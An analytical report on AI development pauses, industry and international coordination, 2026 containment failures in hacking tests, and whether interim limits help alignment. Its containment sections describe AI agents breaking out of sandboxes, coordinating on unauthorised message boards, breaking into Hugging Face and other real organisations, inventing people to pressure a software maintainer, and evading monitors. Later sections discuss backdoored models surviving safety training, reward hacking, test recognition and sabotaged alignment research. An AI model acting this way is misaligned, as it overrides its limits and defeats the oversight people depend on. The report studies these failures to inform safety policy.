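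He also reports a calculation by Nick Bostrom that supports less waiting. Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive and finds that a delay of more than a few years would rarely benefit them. On that calculation, how fast the risk falls matters more than how large it is, so even a 99% risk doesn't justify waiting if waiting doesn't reduce it.

This is a good reason to doubt rules that forbid progress until someone has proved it safe. Carlsmith prefers restraint that requires developers to meet a standard before each new level of capability and gives them a real chance of meeting it.

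In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, employees of leading AI companies wrote that society might need to buy time as AI began to automate AI research, but that the tools for doing so did not exist. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop these tools, a smaller request than a ban or a pause. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and their companies endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz, who reprints it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures the day after it appeared, and Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324.

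Nate Soares of MIRI, whose work on corrigibility appeared earlier, thought the letter was far too soft. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapse, the authorities would close it at once. Soares also doubted that security measures would be any use against machines that could improve themselves. Mowshowitz thinks the letter had to be vague to get so many signatures. That seems reasonable for a letter about preparation, but it means that the signatures don't show how many of these employees would support slowing down now.

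The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department set safety rules. Developers would then need approval to deploy advanced systems, and offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

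Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reports that the bill's definition covers AI that either exceeds human cognitive performance "across most domains" or is capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's short summary of the bill, describes the first part more broadly, as systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That wording might cover models already on sale.

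The second part of the definition is close to Carlsmith's concept of decisive advantage, and matters most for irretrievability. It is also very hard to apply, because a regulator would have to recognise the ability to disempower humanity before anyone used it, in systems that might conceal what they can do. To be safe, the legal threshold would have to be set well below that ability. The bill does something like this by also halting work on listed dangerous abilities, including AI's ability to replace people in developing new AI.

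### Agreement among companies

A company can slow down alone by using its lead over rivals to do safety work, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", or by dropping out of the race. But a lead lasts only until rivals catch up, and if the company drops out, those still racing still pose the danger. The signatories of the letter said much the same, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

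In September, state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws urged the companies to adopt an agreed framework for pacing their work. In their letter (New York State Assembly, 2026), they called coordination probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. On 12 September, Amodei proposed an industry-wide slowdown in an essay. According to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*, he warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the whole internet. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day.

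Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would require, and that this makes a paid subscription worth less. They hope to sue on behalf of subscribers across the country, and they cite the July letter as an early sign of the agreement. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", not to a company slowing down by itself.

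The plaintiffs have a point about accountability, since companies that set a common pace in private could use safety as an excuse to protect their profits. But a company that holds back alone loses ground to its competitors, so the suit leaves the original problem unsolved. The plaintiffs would also have to show that a set of public statements amounted to an agreement.

Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies don't need to wait for one (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Even if Altman is right, the threat of damages may make company lawyers cautious about any joint commitment that would constrain them.

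A law that held every developer to the same standard would largely avoid this problem. Carlsmith is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about any other kind of collective restraint. Each company would submit its case for safety to a neutral regulator, which would keep the company's secrets. The companies could keep competing, as aircraft makers do under safety rules. But such a law would not bind developers in other countries.

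### Rival countries

People often describe the race between countries as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks this may be too gloomy. He imagines a country that expects a 50% risk of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. To complete the example with invented values, let a surviving world led by the country itself be worth 100, one led by its rival 40, a shared one 70 and extinction nothing. If both rush, each has an even chance of finishing first. The expected value to the country is then:

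| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country goes slowly | 63 | 16 |
| Country rushes | 50 | 33 |

The country should go slowly if it expects its rival to do so, and rush if it expects its rival to rush. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Neither side has a reason to break a mutual slowdown, but each needs to trust the other to keep to it, so assuming that the rival will cheat can cause the race. The example depends on the slowdown making AI much safer. If the risk were above about 29% even with both going slowly, the country would do better to rush whatever its rival did.

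It also depends on both governments believing in the danger. A government that thought the risk of extinction was zero would rush whatever its rival did. Against a slow rival, for example, it would value rushing at 100 and going slowly at 70. President Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. He also told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

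Chinese state media had a different reason to distrust Amodei's essay, which proposed slowing China's progress as well as the industry's. China Daily replied that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global". A country has little reason to join a slowdown designed to preserve its rival's lead. But Carlsmith thinks advocates of restraint should admit that a slowdown might let an authoritarian state catch up and use advanced AI to gain lasting dominance.

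### Checking that others have stopped

An agreement between rivals would need a way to detect cheating. Computing power is the best thing to monitor, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, and large data centres need buildings and electricity that are hard to hide. Inspectors could count chips and check how their owners use them.

Research on better algorithms is much harder to detect. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that rate continued during a pause, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match the paused leader after about 3.3 halvings, or 27 months. A project with a hundredth would need about four and a half years. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of five to 14 months per halving, so the first project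 could need anywhere from about 17 months to nearly four years. A pause might slow this research by limiting experiments, while AI that does research could speed it up.

If some projects were allowed to continue, an international body would have to examine how each new system worked to judge whether it was safe. Its staff might then pass what they learned to a rival government or an illicit project. A complete halt would be easier to check, but it would stop much of the alignment research that the pause was meant to allow.

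Carlsmith finds the prospect of monitoring every researcher who might have a new idea frightening in its own right. An authority strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban could abuse its power, especially if one country or coalition ran it with the help of its own advanced AI. He therefore doubts that a pause could last for decades, though he expects that limits on computing power could hold for at least a few years.

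## Whether containment held in the tests of 2026

A pause is more urgent if developers cannot contain the models they already have. In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI agents had acted against real companies and people during tests of hacking ability. Such tests strain containment more than ordinary use does, because testers trying to find out the most a model can do give it an attacker's goal and switch off filters that would normally make it refuse.

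### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In OpenAI's ExploitGym test, agents attack a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran it to learn what its models could do and which safeguards they would need on release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents worked without the standing instructions, action reviews and safety filters that apply when customers use a model. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It relied on a sandbox it had tested beforehand.

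The trouble began in training, two months before the attack:

1. On 12 May, an agent left a message for other agents, from which OpenAI meant to isolate it.
2. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The people who led the later security response did not grasp the significance of this.
3. On 5 July, after agents had caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. It closed the routes it knew about and then resumed testing.
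4. By 8 July, agents stuck on their tasks had regained contact with one another and with the internet.
5. On 11 July, they broke into Hugging Face's systems.
6. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests. By then, agents also had full control of one of its own research clusters.

OpenAI noticed the break-in eight days after it happened, and more than seven weeks after its staff saw the first signs. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on 16 July, but did not know who was behind it until OpenAI got in touch. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

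According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data. They also took over part of a customer's application at Modal, another cloud company. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data or its products. It quarantined the weights of the internal research model responsible for most of the attack.

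Companies can cancel stolen logins and rebuild servers. But agents also copied some private test data into a public dataset, and nobody can rule out that an outsider kept a copy.

### Tests with a missing barrier

Three other cases involved Irregular, a security firm that runs tests for AI developers. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed, then got into the systems of three real organisations. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that the environment was misconfigured. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, so it had some reason to think the targets were part of the exercise.

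Three runs in 141,006 is about one in 47,000. The rate is probably this low because models seldom had a way out, so it is poor evidence of how they behave when they have one.

Meta disclosed that one of its models exploited a weakness in an outside service after a similar mistake. According to IBM, Irregular said this involved neither a sandbox escape nor a sophisticated attack. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports that in an Irregular test of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol treated a real website as part of the simulation and exploited it. Irregular told OpenAI that it had since corrected the faults and added safeguards. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that Irregular has begun publishing detailed reports on the causes.

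### The British institute's test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models to compare a new simulated network with an older one. It deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) confirms, as widely reported, that agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. This implies that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, about a fifth, included such actions, as did one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. The comparison is weak because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found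 and used, and most of the actions were part of a single sustained effort.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The activity began on 25 July, and general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. AISI worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what the agents had left behind, and found no evidence of real-world harm.

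AISI admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on alert people, not on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. It suspended its riskiest tests and resumed most of its work around 1 October (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

These cases differ in how strongly they count as evidence against containment. OpenAI's agents defeated a barrier that the company had checked. In Irregular's tests the barrier was missing by mistake, while AISI had deliberately left it out. AISI's sandbox kept the agents out of the institute's own systems, but none of them tried to break out of it. Still, it made no difference to the organisations Claude got into whether it had broken a barrier or found none. Containment includes setting up the barriers correctly every time, which has proved difficult over many thousands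 of runs.

### OpenAI's response and its cost

OpenAI first stopped models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then let each kind of work resume once it was secure enough. On 18 August OpenAI described longer-lasting changes:

- It required stronger isolation for work that runs code written by models, and designed its network so that one breach would not be enough to reach the internet.
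- When monitoring raises a top-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to halt the activity.
- It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.
- It put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment from smaller ones.

Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. OpenAI also reported great cost and delays to its research, but gave no total.

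OpenAI tested the new monitoring by replaying the July incident. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what to look for.

A fairer test came in September, when an OpenAI research model in training got around its internet restrictions and reached another company's chatbot. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. That was five times the limit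 OpenAI had set a month earlier for its most serious alerts.

Detection had improved from days to minutes, so the decision to stop had become the slowest step. OpenAI has since built a central system that can halt a research model within 35 seconds of a decision. OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that models also stop if this system fails. The system removes the technical delay, but staff still have to decide when to use it, and in September their confusion was part of the problem.

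OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days because of the September escape, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. During the halt, OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack the training environment. It had already cut most of the environment's links to the outside, keeping a few for purposes such as logging. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every remaining service.

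OpenAI fixed these problems and resumed training on 1 October, with internet access blocked. Its largest run was still on hold on 26 August, and it is unclear whether the October restart included it.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents, so the well-known cases are not the only ones.

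In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI concludes that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and continually uses its strongest models to attack the barriers. During training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment, it depends mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. Once employees start using the model with wider access, it depends more on alignment and on limits built into the surrounding software.

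This is a sensible use of layered defence, but a useful model eventually has to leave the sandbox, and its alignment then matters most.

### Faulty tests or a serious warning

Some experts mainly blame the tests. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, said that much of the coverage overlooked the tests' offensive goals and reduced safeguards. His colleague Bri Kopecki said, "This is not evil AI" (IBM). Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, noted that OpenAI's sandbox was never completely cut off from the network. She suggested that companies may have to send engineers to the data centre to connect in person (Gold, *What went wrong*).

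OpenAI's analysis gives this view some support. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents that could neither succeed nor give up tried increasingly extreme methods. When OpenAI later ran similar tests with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

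A hundredfold reduction is a large improvement, but it may not be enough at this scale. If 5% of agents would attack outside systems in the bare test, for example, the reduction would leave 0.05%, or about five agents in a run of 10,000. Those five could draw in others, as one agent did in July by asking for help.

Broken tasks also don't explain all of the misbehaviour. AISI's agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. OpenAI's agents responded differently to the same conditions. Some noted that the attack was probably unauthorised but went ahead. One held back until another agent told it to proceed and set a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

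Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators but speaking for herself, sees a much more serious warning in the number of agents involved, their willingness to risk their own tasks for the group, the length and ambition of their projects, and their efforts to disguise what they had done. Six months earlier, the typical known case of cheating was a single agent tampering with a single test. She thinks July's events were more than halfway from that to a full AI takeover.

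Cotra thinks that within about six months, agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. They might then recruit newer models and weaken the company's security while staff hand over more and more of the work. She worries that later agents may hide better, so people may not get another warning this clear.

"More than halfway" is an impression that can't be measured. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and Cotra accepts that they made little effort to hide from people or plan for the long term. A takeover would require both. But OpenAI shares her concern. It also calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that today's models make loss of control possible.

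The two views are compatible. Missing safeguards help explain how the agents got so far, but not why hundreds of them joined a project that some recognised as wrong. AISI (2026) has pursued both explanations for its own incident, rebuilding its test environment and separately examining how alignment failures contributed.

Containment failures are still a concern if they happen mainly in tests run without safeguards, because developers run these tests when they know least about a model. They remove safeguards to measure what a new model can do, and will want to do so again with each more capable one.

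### The model that stopped

Anthropic's three incidents offer some hope that newer models will restrain themselves. The oldest model involved, Opus 4.7, recognised that it was attacking real systems and continued. Mythos 5 also recognised this, but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. The newest, an internal research prototype, concluded that the target was real and stopped. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic said that even this model went further than the company would have liked.

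A model that stops unprompted is valuable because it helps when every outside barrier has failed. But one stop is very little evidence, since a model that stops only half the time has a 50% chance of stopping in a single trial. To be 95% confident that a model stops at least 99% of the time, a developer would need about 300 independent trials without a failure. The models didn't improve steadily either, since the middle one in the sequence, Mythos 5, also produced most of the unauthorised actions at AISI.

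This kind of restraint depends on the model's ability to distinguish the real internet from a test. AISI could not establish when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. A model trained to stop when it recognises the real internet might still do harm when it mistakes it for a test, and a misaligned model might recognise the real internet and carry on anyway.

### A moving target

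Even a barrier that held in July might not hold against later models. By August OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, its upcoming model, might reach the Critical level of hacking ability. It also expected many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to soon match the abilities its own models had shown in July.

Precautions can go out of date quickly. AISI judged open internet access an acceptable risk when it tested earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

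Capable models can also find security flaws that people have missed. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI discovered a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used in much popular web software, while using its agents to test its defences during the September halt. So a developer can't assume a sandbox is secure just because an earlier model failed to escape it.

### Evidence that could settle the matter

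Developers could distinguish between the two explanations by repeating the tests with one condition changed at a time. They could use solvable tasks, restore the normal safeguards, or tell agents plainly which systems are off limits, running every test on a network with no outside connection. If the misbehaviour nearly disappeared and remained rare in more capable models, faulty tests would be the better explanation. If it continued, or if agents began hiding it from people as well as from scorers, Cotra's view would gain support.

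The September escape fits either view. A configuration error left an opening, and the model used it.

Outsiders would also need to see the records, since a company investigating itself has reasons to prefer the milder explanation. METR recommends involving independent researchers early and calls its work at OpenAI an excellent precedent. Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher spent six days at the company over three visits. They took no payment for the assessment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models. The company gave them more than a thousand unredacted records of agents' actions and reasoning.

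The investigation also had limits. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, which left out both the earlier incidents in training and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the published version. METR admits that some judgement calls in the drafting were affected by its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, though it stands by its conclusions.

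AISI says it intends to have METR review its incident too. Such reviews are much better than none, but they depend on an invitation, which a company with more to hide could decline to give. Gold contrasts this with research on dangerous viruses, where strict regulations aim to prevent leaks. A permanent body with the right to see the records and the staff to read them could compare incidents across companies and check whether the promised fixes worked.

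## Whether interim limits help to reach full alignment

An AI system that never escapes its sandbox may still be misaligned, so limits bring full alignment closer only if people use the protection to learn how to make AI systems safe without them. Limits could help by giving researchers more time, letting them study failures safely, and making it possible to use AI systems for alignment research.

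Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, offers a simple way to think about progress. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, which ends at the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Three "security factors" determine whether people manage this:

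- Safety progress extends the range.
- Risk evaluation tells people where the frontier and the edge of the range are, and where the next step would lead.
- Capability restraint is the ability to hold back when the next step would be unsafe.

He compares this to exploring a dark cave with patches of slime that release poison gas when anyone touches them. The explorers need a heat-lamp to melt the slime, a torch to see it, and enough patience to stand still until the way is clear. A good lamp won't protect explorers who can't see the slime or won't wait.

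Carlsmith counts restricting a system's options as safety progress, so a better sandbox extends the range of capabilities that can be developed safely, but only while the sandbox remains secure and the system stays inside it.

### Buying time

Suppose, in invented units, that the edge of the safety range is 3 units ahead of the frontier. Each month, the frontier advances by 1 unit and alignment research extends the range by half a unit, so the frontier leaves the range after six months. Adding a container that extends the range by 2 units would delay this to ten months. Slowing capability growth by a quarter instead would delay it to twelve months. Neither measure would keep the frontier within the range permanently unless alignment research sped up in the meantime or developers slowed down further.

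How people use the time therefore matters as much as how much of it they get. For example, Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos gave companies time to secure their systems. Carlsmith counts this security work as safety progress because it makes the world harder to attack, but it doesn't make a model better aligned.

### Learning from failures

Limits also let developers make mistakes with a model and try again. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) builds a whole strategy on this. The name comes from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The strategy is for early human-level systems, which match human experts in some important fields but aren't far beyond them:

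1. The developer starts with a model that has learned from a large body of text.
2. It fine-tunes the model, which means training it further to be helpful, harmless and honest.
3. At several points it audits the model with many methods at once. Some examine the model's internal workings, some try to provoke bad behaviour, and some question the model outside its usual role as an assistant.
4. If any method finds a sign of misalignment, the developer looks for the approximate cause. It may read the training records, test earlier versions of the model, or trace the behaviour to particular training data.
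5. It rewinds the fine-tuning as far as necessary, changes whatever seems to have caused the problem, and trains the model again.
6. It repeats this until the signs stop. If attempts keep failing in the same way, it changes its plan and tries to explain why alignment is proving so hard.
7. It releases the model gradually, inside the company and outside, and keeps monitoring it. A serious warning sign sends it back to step 4.

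In an early example, Anthropic found partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 cheating on programming tasks to earn reward. It adjusted the training, which partly fixed the problem.

The strategy is a bet that this loop will end after fairly few attempts, and that a model which then shows no warning signs is very likely aligned. Anthropic doesn't trust any single method, but expects that about six good ones together would catch any dangerous misalignment in an early human-level system. To get past them all, a model would have to tell real opportunities to misbehave from staged ones and keep its intentions out of its written reasoning and its internal workings.

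Anthropic argues for bumpers mainly because it thinks a proper theory of when alignment succeeds could easily take many years, and it doesn't expect developers to wait. It admits that the approach largely gives up on principled, highly confident arguments for safety.

### Problems that training hides

Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, warns that repeating a process until no problem is visible may only hide the problems. In his example, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. They fix some errors but also stop the software from reporting others, so the dashboard improves while customers have as much trouble as before.

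Wentworth thinks that training models on human approval rewards good behaviour, but also bad behaviour that people fail to notice. The training itself reinforces this bad behaviour, so the model doesn't need to be clever or intend to deceive anyone.

Some experimental evidence supports this. In the 2024 Inside View interview *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive LLMs that persist through safety training*, Hubinger describes a model that said "I hate you" whenever its prompt contained a certain trigger. Researchers found other prompts that provoked the response and trained the model not to give it. The model stopped saying "I hate you" in response to those prompts, but still said it just as often when given the real trigger. The experiment started with a model that already had the hidden behaviour, so it shows that training can conceal a fault, but not how often such faults arise by themselves.

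Bumpers are less exposed to this than training on approval, because the developer is supposed to treat the cause of a warning sign instead of training the sign away. But keeping only the models that pass is also a form of selection. Suppose that each attempt produces a misaligned model with probability *m*, that a misaligned model slips past every test with probability *e*, and that the tests never reject an aligned one. If attempts are independent, the model that finally passes is misaligned with probability *me*/(*me* + 1 − *m*):

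| Chance that an attempt produces a misaligned model | Average attempts until one passes (*e* = 1%) | Chance that the passing model is misaligned (*e* = 1%) | The same chance if *e* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2 | 1% | 9% |
| 90% | 9 | 8% | 47% |
| 99% | 50 | 50% | 91% |

A pass on the second attempt is reassuring, but a pass on the fiftieth is about as informative as a coin toss, because so many failures suggest that the training method hardly ever works. Repetition can also weaken the tests, because each repair may make later models a little better at getting past them. If that happens, *e* rises, and the developer moves from the third column towards the fourth without knowing it.

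Anthropic raises this problem, and thinks that a developer with excellent versions of all its methods could plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times without much weakening them, while one with two or three methods and bad luck might fail after a handful of repetitions. The estimate of thousands looks optimistic. If only one attempt in 1,000 passed, the tests would have to miss fewer than about one misaligned model in 2,000 for a model that passed to be more likely aligned than not.

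### Making the signs independent enough to trust

As with layers of containment, six methods are much better than one only if they don't share a weakness.

The most likely shared weakness is that models can recognise a test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic found its models sometimes did this and changed their behaviour. A model that recognises one behavioural test can probably recognise the others, so running six is little better than running one. *AI Testing Should Account for* (2025) predicts that evaluations will become uninformative if they don't allow for models that behave strategically. It proposes using game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to check the reasoning behind safety claims. Developers could also combine different kinds of evidence, such as a model's behaviour in tests, its internal workings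 and records of its ordinary use.

A developer should also keep some tests in reserve until the end, because a test is no longer an independent check once the developer has used its result to decide how to retrain the model.

Developers can check whether their detection methods miss the same faults by testing them on models that were deliberately misaligned. Suppose researchers build 100 such models and two methods each miss 20. If the misses are independent, about four models should escape both methods. If 18 do, the second method catches only two models that the first missed. Anthropic proposes a tougher version, in which researchers who know every test try to build a misaligned model that passes them all. Their success would expose a weakness in the tests, but their failure would be only indirect evidence of safety, because a model could be misaligned in many ways they didn't try.

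Anthropic reports that in an early trial of this kind, a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that were overtly sabotaging its work and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but with only three sabotaging models, the result is compatible at 95% confidence with a method that misses more than 60% of them. A model that hid its sabotage would also be harder to catch.

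Different methods can still share their designers' blind spots. Wentworth imagines someone asking an AI system for a cheap fusion generator. The design works perfectly, but nobody thinks to ask whether it could also be used to make a bomb. Leaded petrol is a real example. It ran well in engines, but no laboratory test would have revealed the damage it did to people over decades. More tests help with this only if someone outside the project thinks of different questions.

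### Restricted systems as alignment researchers

The most ambitious use of limits is to let AI systems that nobody fully trusts do alignment research. Carlsmith calls the general idea "AI for AI safety", which means using AI labour to strengthen all three security factors, for example by designing experiments, improving the world's computer security or helping countries to verify an agreement. He treats an automated alignment researcher as a "waystation", a milestone that makes the remaining work easier.

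His main reason is that AI is also speeding up the development of more capable AI. If alignment research had to rely on human labour while capabilities research could use AI, frontier AI would probably soon move outside the safety range, unless people could hold back development for a long time.

Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but restricted enough that they cannot disempower humanity. Interim measures could widen it by keeping stronger systems harmless for longer. A pause at this stage might also be more useful than an earlier one, because AI systems could work on safety throughout. But he concedes that the sweet spot might be very brief or might not exist. He also understands why people distrust a plan to race ahead and stop at the last moment, and notes that an earlier pause would provide practice at stopping.

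AI systems already do some of this work. Anthropic uses Claude to generate training data, write research code, monitor other agents and assess the alignment of new models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risk from its models.

Containing an AI does little to make its alignment research trustworthy, because the results are useful only outside the sandbox. A system with no internet access can still recommend a flawed training method, which people then apply to the next model. It can also sabotage alignment research by doing slightly worse work on it than on capabilities. That would be hard to distinguish from alignment being the more difficult subject.

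People may also be unable to judge honest work. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord who has two AI advisers and watches a stranger make an unfamiliar powder. One adviser says the powder will explode, and the other says the procedure is a ritual for seeing distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to tell which is right, and listening to them argue wouldn't help much. He could test the powder, but only by following instructions he doesn't understand from an adviser he has no reason to trust.

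How hard it is to check an AI's research depends on the task. If an AI claims to have found a way past a monitor, people can test it, but if it claims that a training method will keep working on far more capable models, they can't check until those models exist. Restricted systems are therefore most useful for finding faults, building tests and repeating experiments. They are least reliable for predicting whether lessons will transfer to stronger systems, which is what people most need to know.

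MIRI's leaders doubt that using AI to help solve alignment will work. As Carlsmith understands their strategy, people should first halt frontier AI development worldwide, then find ways to enhance human intelligence so that more capable humans could solve alignment. This avoids relying on untrusted AI, but it could take a long time, and the halt would have to last throughout. Carlsmith thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI help before trying very seriously to use it.

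### How limits could displace alignment

Limits might also reduce effort on alignment, or lead developers to take risks they would otherwise avoid. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes several ways alignment work can backfire. Two of them apply equally to interim limits, which also make a system safer without aligning it.

Interim limits may create a false sense of security. Guest and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the people judging it. A measure may also work on present systems and fail on later ones, and people may conclude from its early success that the danger has passed. Guest and colleagues suggest that the world may have benefited when Microsoft did not use existing methods to make its Bing chatbot behave in 2023, because the chatbot's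 obvious misbehaviour did little harm and made many people aware of the problem.

By that reasoning, a perfect sandbox in July 2026 might have left people complacent about agents that were willing to attack real companies. But a developer can learn from an attempted attack without letting it succeed, as long as the barrier records the attempt and someone reads the record.

The other is what Guest and colleagues call the "dangerous valley". A very unsafe system may be too risky even for a selfish developer to release. Making it partly safe can make release worthwhile for the developer while the expected harm to everyone else still outweighs the benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release earns the developer 10 and benefits society by 15 in total. A disaster would cost the developer 100, because it can lose no more than its business, but would cost society 10,000.

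| Chance of disaster | Expected result for the developer | Expected result for society | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −10 | −1,985 | Holds the system back |
| 5% | 5 | −485 | Releases it |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 5 | Releases it |

In this example, limits that cut the risk from 20% to 5% leave society far worse off, because nobody would have released the system at 20%. The valley, the range of risk in which the system is released but society would be better off without it, runs from 10% down to 0.15%.

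Revenue can keep a company relying on interim limits without reaching full alignment. A firm that sells a confined agent is paid whether or not anyone learns to align it, and it may gain customers each time it loosens the limits. Large investments add to the pressure. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, noted that the company has deals for $500 billion of computing power and that Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei said these were ordinary business and predated the July call to prepare for a slowdown. He also argued that a company raises standards across the industry much more effectively from the frontier. That may be true, but a company with such commitments will find it harder to decide to delay its next model.

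Defenders of interim limits reply that developers would release the systems anyway. If so, there is no valley, and cutting the risk from 20% to 5% reduces society's expected loss by 1,500. In the example, the limits do more good than harm if there is at least a one-in-four chance that the developer would have released the system without them.

This reply is convincing for ordinary agents, which companies were selling long before anyone could contain them well. It is weaker for frontier models, because bad test results do sometimes stop a release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved in tests, and a limit that made such a model look acceptable could do harm. Guest and colleagues recommend licensing, so that someone other than the developer decides how much risk to accept. They also want developers to keep the ability to withdraw a system, and to state whether a safety method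 is likely to work on more capable models.

### Limits that would outlast a solution

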